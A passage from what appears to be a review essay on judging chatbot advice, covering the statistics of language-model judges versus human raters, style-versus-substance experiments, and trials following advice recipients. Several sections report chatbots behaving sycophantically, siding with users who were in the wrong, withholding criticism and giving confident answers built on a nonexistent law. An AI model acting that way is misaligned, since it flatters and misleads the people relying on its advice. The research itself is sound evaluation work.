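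The study of chatbot answers in Indian languages provides a check. On task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges correlated 0.418 with single raters and that raters correlated 0.474 with each other. For three raters, the formula gives:

0.418 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.474)) = 0.418 × 1.241 = 0.519

The observed correlation with the three-person mean was also 0.519. Given the same judge scores, a reader who compared 0.519 with 0.474 would conclude that the judges outperformed people, but one who compared 0.418 with 0.474 would conclude the opposite.

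The increase is larger when raters disagree more. Averaging 16 raters multiplies the judge's correlation by 1.37 if *h* is 0.5, but by 2.18 if *h* is 0.158, the figure for the managers who rated advice on business decisions. The judge's correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average therefore corresponds to only about 0.33 with a single manager. (This is approximate, because that study used rank correlations.)

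The remedy is to score a judge and a held-out rater against the average of the remaining raters, as Mukherjee and colleagues did. For task quality, their results were 0.49 for a judge and 0.55 for a held-out rater, as the formula predicts, so the judges did slightly worse than a person.

A judge can do better than a human rater in a matched comparison without having better judgment, though. No correlation can exceed 1, and for a very large panel the formula approaches *r*/√*h*, so a judge's correlation with single raters can be as high as √*h*. If raters correlate 0.474 with each other, the maximum is 0.69. A judge would reach it by predicting the average rating perfectly, including any errors in that average.

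### A judge that always names the majority's choice

Something similar happens with votes. Suppose that everyone must choose one of two answers, and that a share *p* of people, at least half, would choose the more popular one. Two randomly chosen people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A judge that always names the more popular answer agrees with a random person with probability *p*, which is never lower:

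*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*) ≥ 0

Suppose two random people agree 81% of the time overall, and a judge always picks the majority's choice. How often the judge agrees with a random person depends on how people's disagreements are spread across the pairs. The rate is lowest if people are unanimous on 62% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 38%, which gives 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 81%. It is highest if people split in the same proportion on every pair. The majority's share *p* then satisfies *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.81, so the judge's agreement rate is *p* = (1 + √0.62) / 2, or about 89%. Every other pattern gives a rate in between.

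In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench labelers 85% of the time, and the labelers agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's figure is in the middle of the range calculated above, so it is not evidence that GPT-4 had better judgment than people, although it may have. The calculation assumes that both figures describe the same pairs and the same population of voters, which is only roughly true of MT-Bench because the two figures come from different subsets of the votes.

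Better judgment could lower the agreement rate. Suppose that 89.4% of people choose the more popular answer in every pair, but that in a fifth of pairs the other answer is wiser. A judge that always chose the wiser answer would agree with a random person on 0.8 × 0.894 + 0.2 × 0.106, or about 74% of pairs. Two people would agree with each other on 81% of pairs, and a judge that always chose the more popular answer would agree with a random person on 89%. A developer who compared the two judges by agreement rate would therefore choose the one that follows the majority.

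### Tests for replacing human raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the matched comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one rater and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. The judge's advantage probability is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the omitted rater. The rater's advantage probability is defined the same way, and because ties count for both, the two can add up to more than 1.

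The judge counts as beating a rater if the data show that its advantage probability is higher than the rater's, or lower by less than a chosen margin. The researcher repeats the comparison for every rater, corrects for running several tests, and passes the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

The margin reflects the savings from using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts, who cost the most. A judge can therefore do somewhat worse than the experts and still pass. The models they examined passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3 and failed on nearly all of them when it was below 0.05. For advice, the harm a bad verdict could do seems a better basis for the margin than the rater's fee, and Calderon and colleagues list the consequences of mistakes among the possible justifications.

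They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. No model passed on a set of 120 MT-Bench comparisons, even with the most generous margin. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of them and did at least as well as the left-out rater on 77%. But each comparison had only about two ratings, so leaving one rater out usually left only one other to compare against, which may explain part of the failure.

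In another dataset, which is much closer to advice, four experts had rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed when the researchers combined all ten rated qualities. When the researchers tested each quality separately, all six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the others. The models tended to struggle where a rater needed emotional intelligence or an understanding of the young person's situation.

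Calderon and colleagues also prove that the best judge on their test would always give the raters' majority label for categories and their mean for numerical scores. Either judge would have an advantage probability of 1. They treat the raters' collective view as a stand-in for the truth and recommend using experts where possible. This is reasonable if most experts are right about most items, but the test can't show whether they are.

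The test also requires the same people to rate many of the same items, which is rare in large collections of votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

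They applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations when prompted to reason step by step, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Replacing a person's label with a judge's sometimes increased agreement. On Scruples, a collection of people's ethical judgments about real-life anecdotes, using Gemini 3.1 Pro's label raised alpha from 0.38 to 0.45. Omar and colleagues suggest that a judge that passes and raises agreement is a better choice than another person from the same pool. But a judge that predicts the majority's view would raise agreement even if the majority was wrong.

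One dataset, of images, had correct labels. There, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. People got 94% of these labels right, so this is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right. The test can't be checked this way on advice, which has no correct labels.

A model can also pass while agreeing poorly with some of the raters. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. Only one passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

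### Votes from people who accept more than one answer

Both tests treat a rater's label as that person's whole opinion. Suppose ten social workers must choose between advising the council worker to stay and advising her to move, and six choose staying. All ten may consider both answers acceptable, or each may consider the answer they rejected wrong. A judge that prefers moving agrees with 40% of them either way, but its choice is acceptable to all ten in the first case and to only four in the second.

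Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot recover this difference from the votes, even if raters make no careless mistakes, unless the form offers a separate option for each combination of acceptable answers. In this example, an "either is fine" option would be enough. In their simulations, adding such an option made one rating per item as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

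The lost information matters most when people and the judge break ties differently. Suppose both would accept either "yes" or "no" as an answer to whether a piece of advice is harmful, but people tend to choose "no" and the judge tends to choose "yes". They would appear to disagree even though they accept the same answers. In the simulations, agreement with the majority label was an unreliable way to choose a judge under these conditions, and careless mistakes by raters usually mattered less than this difference in breaking ties.

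Guerdan and colleagues found a large effect in an example about toxic comments. They varied the assumed probability that a rater who had not marked a comment as toxic would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable label. When this probability was 0.2 or less, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of five judges at reproducing people's decisions about which comments to remove. At 0.3, Claude matched 55% of the decisions and Mistral Small matched 84%. Claude agreed with the majority label more often than Mistral Small in both cases, because the votes had not changed.

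In the final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In the largest gap they found, judges chosen by standard methods performed 31% worse than those chosen with ratings that let people mark every reasonable answer.

### Why agreement does not carry over to wisdom

Suppose that every piece of advice has a true but unobservable wisdom score. Contested questions make this assumption doubtful, but it favours the judge's defenders by giving the judge's scores something definite to track. Suppose also that the judge's scores correlate 0.8 with the average rating, and that the average rating correlates 0.5 with wisdom. These two correlations do not guarantee that the judge's scores correlate positively with wisdom.

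To see why this doesn't follow, write *a* for the first correlation and *b* for the second, and put all scores on a standard scale. The judge's scores and the wisdom scores each consist of a part that goes along with the average rating and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it:

judge = *a* × average rating + √(1 − *a*²) × judge's leftover

wisdom = *b* × average rating + √(1 − *b*²) × wisdom's leftover

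The parts that go along with the average rating contribute *ab* to the correlation between judge and wisdom. The two leftovers can correlate anywhere from −1 to 1, so the full range is:

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) = 0.40 ± 0.52

The judge's correlation with wisdom may therefore lie anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. It would be 0.40 if the leftovers were unrelated. It would be higher if the judge's scores differed from the raters' in ways that reflected wisdom, such as giving more credit to an answer that tells the council worker to find out why her father falls. It would be lower if the judge gave more weight to headings than the raters did, and answers with many headings were less wise than their ratings implied.

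All three correlations must be computed on the same items, but the distributions can have any shape. The calculation gives the possible values but not their probabilities.

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret correlations as angles, which makes the result easier to picture. The cosine of the angle between two sets of scores is their correlation, so 0.8 is an angle of 37° and 0.5 is an angle of 60°. Judge and wisdom can be as close as 60° − 37° = 23° or as far apart as 60° + 37° = 97°, and any angle above 90° means a negative correlation. If both known correlations are positive, a positive link is guaranteed only when the two angles add up to less than 90°, which is the same as:

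*a*² + *b*² > 1

In the example, the squares sum to 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89, which is below 1, so the condition fails. A judge that correlated 0.9 with the average rating would meet the condition, but its correlation with wisdom could still be as low as 0.07. For the judges that correlated 0.519 with the three-person average on task quality, the condition would hold only if that average correlated more than 0.85 with whatever quality they were meant to measure.

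As a judge's agreement with the average rating increases, the range of its possible correlations with wisdom narrows towards the raters' own correlation of 0.5. A judge that matched the average rating perfectly would therefore correlate exactly 0.5 with wisdom. Ranking judges by agreement would also place many worse judges above one that measured wisdom perfectly, because that judge would correlate only 0.5 with the average rating.

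### Errors that averaging keeps

Averaging human raters, like averaging judges, keeps any error they share. Suppose that the scores of a very large panel average out to:

average rating = 0.6 × wisdom + 0.8 × fluency

Wisdom and fluency are standardized and uncorrelated, so the average rating has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A judge that responds only to fluency correlates 0.8 with this average and 0 with wisdom. That 0 is the lowest value the range above allows for these correlations, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

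Suppose each person's score is this average plus a personal error that is independent of everyone else's and also has a variance of 1. Any two raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation with wisdom is 0.42 for a single rater's scores, 0.55 for the mean of five raters, and 0.60 for the mean of a huge panel. Adding more raters cannot raise the correlation above 0.60, because they all give the same weight to fluency.

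The fluency-only judge also passes the matched comparison. When one of three raters is held out, the judge's scores correlate 0.65 with the mean of the other two, compared with 0.58 for the held-out rater's scores. A judge that measured wisdom perfectly would reach only 0.49 and appear worse than a person.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that no test based on human ratings can detect errors that the judge and the raters share. They also simulated raters who tended towards one wrong label. Judges more accurate than these raters passed 91% of the time, compared with 100% for judges with the same tendency. The effect was small because the correct label was still the most common choice. It would probably be larger if most raters preferred the fluent answer.

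The best reply is that wisdom and fluency may often occur together in practice. The table shows how the example changes if the two have a correlation of 0.5 and the raters' weights stay the same. The percentages assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| | Wisdom and fluency uncorrelated | Wisdom and fluency correlated 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency-only judge and average rating | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average rating and wisdom | 0.60 | 0.82 |
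| Fluency-only judge and wisdom | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pairs in which the judge picks the higher-rated answer | 80% | 86% |
| Pairs in which the judge picks the wiser answer | 50% | 67% |

With the correlation, the judge is useful because it picks the wiser answer in two pairs out of three, even though it doesn't respond to wisdom at all. Its success depends on which answers are in the collection. It would still choose the polished answer to the council worker, and a chatbot trained to raise its scores could become more fluent without becoming any wiser.

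Comparing agreement across different collections of answers can reveal a judge that responds only to fluency. In a collection where wiser answers tend to be less fluent (a correlation of −0.5), its correlation with the average rating would fall from 0.90 to 0.69. A judge that stayed at 0.90 in both collections would have to be responding to something besides fluency.

Varied raters help in a similar way. Return to the uncorrelated case and add a second panel whose average is 0.8 × wisdom + 0.6 × fluency. The fluency-only judge correlates 0.8 with the first panel and 0.6 with the second. Suppose that another judge correlates 0.8 with the first panel and 0.9 with the second, and let *w* and *f* be its correlations with wisdom and fluency:

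0.6*w* + 0.8*f* = 0.8

0.8*w* + 0.6*f* = 0.9

The only solution is *w* = 0.86 and *f* = 0.36, so this judge's scores do track wisdom. The first panel's ratings alone could not have shown this, since both judges' scores correlate 0.8 with them.

The argument works only if the two panels weigh wisdom and fluency differently and the researcher knows the weights. Counsellors and lay readers might differ in this way, or they might both favour long, well-organised answers. To find out, a researcher would have to vary the style of the advice while keeping its content the same, and measure how each group's ratings change.

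## Experiments that separate how advice sounds from what it says

Researchers can separate tone from substance by rewriting the same advice in a different style or by asking raters about each one.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked raters about specific behaviours instead of overall quality. They took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judge models from other companies, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 8,930 of the replies on nine behaviours, which the researchers grouped into soothing, reframing and endorsing.

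Suppose the council worker had complained that her brother leaves their father's care entirely to her. A soothing reply would tell her that anyone in her position would be exhausted. A reframing reply might suggest that her brother doesn't know how often their father falls. An endorsing reply would agree that he is selfish, although her account is the only evidence.

Across the replies, soothing the user was almost uncorrelated with endorsing the user's side (a correlation of 0.04). The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the default ones. But compared with the default, the friend replies endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist replies endorsed less and reframed more. The friend replies agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies did.

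Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme then coded 60 of the replies. In a separate study, 94 lay raters each read one post with its three replies and filled in a simplified version of the same rubric, so each reply got about three lay ratings. The agreement figures below are weighted kappas, except for agreement among the lay raters, which is an intraclass correlation.

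| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained raters with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Judges with the trained raters' average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |
| Judges with each other | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lay raters with each other | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Confirmed instances that the lay majority found | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Confirmed absences that the lay majority recognised | 59% | 80% | 86% |

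An instance counts as confirmed if both trained raters marked the behaviour as present. The lay raters' majority vote identified 18 of the 30 confirmed instances of endorsing. With so few instances, the true rate could be from 42% to 75%, so the lay raters were not clearly worse at spotting endorsing than reframing. They identified 86% of the confirmed instances of soothing, but this overstates how well they recognised it, because they also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where the trained raters agreed there was none.

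The trained raters also found endorsing hard to rate, with a kappa of only 0.40 between them. The judges were compared with the raters' average, which is easier to match than a single rater. Because a weighted kappa behaves much like a correlation, the formula for averages can roughly correct for this. After correction, a judge's agreement with a single trained rater on endorsing is about 0.53, compared with 0.40 between the two trained raters. The corresponding figures are about 0.66 and 0.80 on soothing, and about 0.63 and 0.69 on reframing. The judges therefore did somewhat worse than a second trained rater on soothing and reframing and perhaps better on endorsing, although the 95% interval for the 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The researchers also picked replies that covered the whole range of endorsing, which tends to produce higher kappas than a random sample would.

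The scores measure whether a reply endorses the user's view, but not whether it should have. If a user's brother really has refused to help, agreeing with her may be both kind and correct.

### Why the judges found what lay raters missed

A judge trained on the lay majority's labels would learn to leave many endorsements unmarked, because it would learn the misses that lay people have in common. The lay raters agreed so little that some of their misses were probably random, and the judge wouldn't learn those.

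Training a judge on overall ratings would probably be worse. The lay raters gave the friend replies an average of 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist replies 2.78. These scores would give the judge almost no basis for treating the two kinds of reply differently.

Chi and colleagues' comparison is a weak test of their conclusion that helpfulness ratings don't reflect how often replies endorse the user's explanation. The friend replies endorsed it only 13 percentage points more often, so even if each endorsement lowered a reply's rating by a full point, the averages would differ by only about 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference below 0.5 as negligible. A better test would compare the helpfulness ratings of replies that endorsed the user's explanation with those of replies that didn't.

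The two judges avoided the blind spot partly because nobody had tuned them to these lay ratings, and because they checked for one defined behaviour at a time. The researchers wrote the definitions with a clinical psychologist, but these can't be the whole explanation, because the lay raters also had a version of them.

Another part of the explanation may be that models are more critical when they assess someone's conduct than when they reply to that person. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models on posts about personal conflicts and opinions. The models made some criticisms only when the researchers attributed the post to an unnamed third party. When they answered the poster directly, they withheld between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of their criticisms of the poster's actions. A model that flatters people when it gives advice may therefore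 still recognise flattery when it grades advice.

However, the judges in Chi and colleagues' study scored separate behaviours and gave no overall verdict. They could identify endorsing when the rubric named it, but that doesn't show they would have marked a reply down for it if the researchers had asked only which reply was best.

A rubric can also push a judge the other way. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a judge turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model to score well on them. The model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised these values than when they played them down. The effect is small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.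 Still, "supportive" is a natural word to put in a rubric for advice, and it leaves unclear whether a judge should reward comfort or agreement.

### When advice takes the reader's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied tone and substance independently. They chose four family and household disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In each, the top comment blamed the poster, but GPT-4o took the poster's side.

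GPT-4o's own reply served as the sycophantic version. The researchers then had GPT-4o write a second reply in the same style, but had it follow the human comment's arguments and blame the poster. GPT-4o also rewrote both replies in the casual, intimate tone of a close friend, without changing their content. Each dispute therefore had four versions, with each of the two verdicts given in a neutral and a warm tone. Each of the 804 participants imagined being the poster in one dispute and read one version.

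In a second experiment, 800 other people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows the estimated effect of sycophantic advice in both experiments, in points on a 7-point scale.

| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
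| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People who got sycophantic advice rated it about 9% higher, and many called it fair or objective, but they were less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's perspective less often. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person after non-sycophantic advice, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

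The warm tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, their willingness to repair the relationship, or their ratings of the advice's quality. It slightly changed how moral they thought the chatbot was. So in this experiment readers responded to whether the advice agreed with them, which is part of its content, rather than to its friendly tone. A language-model judge that ignored style completely could still prefer advice that agrees with the reader.

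The imagined disputes are better evidence about the quality of advice than the live conversations, because the crowd's verdict gives some reason to think the sycophantic reply was worse. In the live conversations, the non-sycophantic chatbot called people's actions unjustified whatever they had done, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Neither experiment included a reply that assigned fault to both sides, which a good adviser might often give.

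Each participant also saw only one kind of advice, whereas voters on sites such as Chatbot Arena compare two answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for the same preference for agreeable answers in existing votes, using a model to grade how far each answer sided with the user. Across all Arena votes that involved some claim by the user, the more agreeable answer's share of votes was 8.6 percentage points higher than the less agreeable answer's. In just over half the cases, the two answers were equally agreeable.

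When the user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader considered invalid, the difference was 23.4 points on Arena, 3.4 in an older collection of crowd workers' choices, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, a collection gathered in five countries to study differences in values. Nobody rewrote the answers to isolate the effect of agreement, so other differences between them might explain the votes. But the results suggest that a preference for agreement depends heavily on who votes and what they think they are voting on. A judge fitted to Arena votes could learn to reward agreement with a user who is in the wrong, while one fitted to Community Alignment might not.

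### Approval, accuracy and expectations

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared how reliable a chatbot was with how much people liked it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with no added instructions and with three different instructions: to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful ("objective"), to be gently agreeable, or to agree even at the expense of accuracy. On a test in which a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, compared with 59.6% for the version with no added instructions, 44.7% for the gently agreeable version and 8.7% for the most agreeable.

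Two hundred people then each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest, giving it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most agreeable version. The objective version's satisfaction ratings were also about half a point lower than those of the other three.

Naveed and Fain acknowledge that this design can't show whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it, because the instructions changed both. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people disliked the disagreement, since tone made little difference in their study. But they compared only warm and neutral tones, and a chatbot told to point out flaws in people's reasoning may well come across as blunt.

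The study also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so it doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Approval didn't keep rising with agreement, since neither agreeable version got significantly better ratings than the uninstructed one, which already agreed with users a great deal.

Ratings can also depend on things outside the advice. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models on three tasks. Beforehand, a web page described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Before starting the tasks, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of people's work depended on the actual model, not the description.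 Changes in their impressions were related to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, not to how well they had done.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves. This conclusion goes too far for Chatbot Arena, where the chatbots are anonymous. The finding applies better to satisfaction surveys and to thumbs-up buttons inside a named product. None of the tasks (describing an image, writing to an employer and inventing acronyms) involved giving advice.

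But a label can also change ratings of advice. In another experiment in the *Science* paper, Cheng and colleagues told some of 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. People rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher when it was labeled human, but it affected their judgment of the dispute no more than when it was labeled AI. A judge given only the text can't reproduce this effect of the label on ratings, and developers shouldn't want it to.

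### Legal advice from ChatGPT and from lawyers

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, studied advice that lay people can rarely check. Three lawyers and ChatGPT-4o answered the same 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. Participants read half the answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one.

Fifty participants who weren't told the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. When the experiment was repeated with 78 people, the difference was smaller (7.08 to 6.82). It nearly disappeared (7.42 to 7.30) when another 50 participants knew the source, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher when they knew lawyers had written it. In the last experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two sources apart and did only slightly better than chance.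 Given one answer from each source, they would have rated the lawyer's as more lawyer-like 59% of the time.

ChatGPT's answers differed from the lawyers' in both content and style, so the experiments can't show which made ChatGPT's advice more convincing. People probably weren't just trusting longer answers, because ChatGPT's averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. But ChatGPT's were harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

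No one assessed whether the advice was correct, so the participants may have been right to prefer ChatGPT, but one published example suggests otherwise. The question mentioned a section of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT treated this as a real statute and explained what it prohibits. The lawyer guessed that it meant a different act, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and based the advice on that. A reader without legal training would find ChatGPT's answer clearer and more certain, and couldn't tell from the text that it may rest on a law that doesn't exist.

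### Giving judges the same content in a different style

Researchers can hold content fixed more strictly with model judges than with human raters, because they can have a model compare hundreds of nearly identical answers. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 failed 8.7%.

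Later judges are less biased toward longer answers, though the improvement varies between judges. Soumik's markdown test showed that judges preferred formatted answers, a preference human annotators mostly didn't share. Soumik also made 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version. A judge that responded only to content would score zero.

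| | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

On another 25 pairs, in which the shorter answer had been cut off, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore wasn't just choosing the shorter answer when it rejected padding. It still strongly preferred headings and bullet points, so a judge that passes a test on one feature of style may fail a test on another.

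*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve such features, including length, emotional tone and appeals to authority. It found that even judges that were strong for their time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were still swayed by several of them. All these judges are older than the best current models, which may do better.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that models reviewing research papers gave better marks to versions rewritten in more confident language, with the scientific content unchanged. Similar tests in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) change an answer's tone or confidence, or add a plausible academic reference, while keeping its facts and logic the same.

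But changing how confident a text sounds can also change what it claims. "Your father's falls may have a treatable cause" and "your father's falls have a treatable cause" recommend the same visit to the doctor, but what the council worker has said justifies only the first. Inserting a reference likewise adds a claim that evidence exists. A judge that gives the more confident version a higher mark is rewarding a claim that the facts don't support, which is a worse fault in an assessor of advice than favouring bullet points.

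People share some of these weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and other researchers in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human raters and language-model judges. Whether a shared weakness counts as a bias depends on the definition. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines bias as a systematic gap between a judge's confidence and the rate at which people prefer an answer. By that definition, a judge that favours longer answers exactly as often as voters do is unbiased, though it fails a test that holds content fixed. The fluency-only judge, which responds only to presentation, could also count as unbiased if voters judged the same way, but it would fail the fixed-content test.

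None of these experiments gives language-model judges the test that Cheng and colleagues gave readers, which used two opposite verdicts on a personal dispute, each written in a warm and a neutral tone. The test would be easy to run because the 16 replies are public. It would show whether a judge gives higher scores to replies that take the poster's side, as the readers did, or to replies with a warm tone alone, a preference the readers didn't show.

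### Is tone part of good advice?

So far, we have mostly treated tone as something that misleads raters. A counsellor might object that people ask for advice in order to act on it, and they ignore advice that makes them feel stupid or accused. On this view, if the council worker closes the chat after one cold sentence about her pension, the plain answer has failed, even if it was sound. A judge that rewards warmth would then be measuring part of what makes advice work.

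The objection is right in principle, but its weight depends on whether people act less on advice they like less, and these experiments give little evidence that they do. Naveed and Fain's participants liked the objective version least but changed their opinions about as often after talking to it (36% of discussions) as after the uninstructed one (38%). They became less sure of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the uninstructed one, so its arguments seem to have had some effect. In a second study, on email writing, people added about 15 words after the objective version's feedback and 7 after the gently agreeable version's, though their final emails were no better.

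Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that a friendly tone doesn't help people accept criticism. People who read the warm version of the critical reply were not detectably more willing to apologise than those who read the neutral version. Nor does preferring advice necessarily mean acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that neither kind of advice changed what people did when they had real incentives.

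These findings don't rule out a weaker form of the objection. Paid participants finish the conversation whether or not they enjoy it, while an annoyed user can leave or find a more agreeable chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic one. Even the neutral replies in that study were polite, and no experiment here tested rude advice. Trials that follow people for longer could better show whether tone affects what they eventually do.

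The objection also doesn't justify rewarding agreement. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing models for users' well-being, describes the failure as not separating reassurance from endorsement. Chi and colleagues show that a model can separate them, since the therapist replies comforted people more than the default replies did but agreed with them less. A developer therefore doesn't have to accept flattery to get warm advice, but a single score for "supportiveness" would make the two hard to tell apart.

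Scoring tone separately doesn't settle how much it should count. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, all the judges and people who saw a difference found answer A warmer and answer B more direct. Fifteen of the 21 judges preferred A overall, while four of the seven people preferred B. The human majority was narrow, this was only one case, and answer A was missing its ending in the source data. Still, better perception of tone wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because those who saw a difference already agreed on what it was.

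Some choices of wording affect both tone and substance. The psychologist in Szymanski and colleagues' study who wanted a shorter list of symptoms for a reader with OCD was commenting on presentation, but out of concern for how a long list might affect that reader. The same applies to how an adviser tells the council worker that her father may not want her to move in. She may ask him if the adviser puts it tactfully, but careless wording may sound like a reproach for having offered and keep her from ever raising it with him.

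## Trials that follow the people who received advice

A researcher could contact the council worker a month later to find out whether she ever asked her father what he wants. Her answer would be evidence about the advice that doesn't depend on how anybody rated the text. Human raters and language-model judges may both prefer advice with headings, even though headings don't reduce her father's risk of falling.

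One weakness of judging advice by its outcomes is that they depend partly on luck. Suppose half of all advice is sound, and things turn out well for 60% of people who get sound advice and 50% of people who get poor advice. Learning that one person's decision turned out well then raises the probability that the advice was sound from 50% to only 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. Researchers can average out luck by comparing large groups, as long as they assign the advice at random.

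The timing of the follow-up can also affect the result. After three weeks, a woman who followed the plain answer might be worrying about money and waiting for test results, while one who read that there is no wrong decision might still feel relieved. Research on AI tutors has a similar problem. According to the review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), immediate success and durable learning don't always go together, and one tutor made students more engaged but produced no significant short-term gain in learning over reading.

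A questionnaire about the woman's mood also wouldn't measure whether her father was better or worse off. And her own well-being may not be her main aim. She could move in with him, be less happy for years and still believe she had done the right thing.

### Twenty minutes of advice from GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran in July 2025 with 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships, answered questions about that topic, and then had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

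The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of the chatbot. Eight gave personal advice and covered every combination of three choices: detailed or minimal safety instructions, specific or general advice, and access or no access to the participant's personal details. The ninth, the control, talked with participants about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

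Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Even when a GPT-4o grader classed the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, physical symptoms, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Scores of this type normally have a standard deviation of about 1, so these results make even a small average benefit over hobby chat unlikely.

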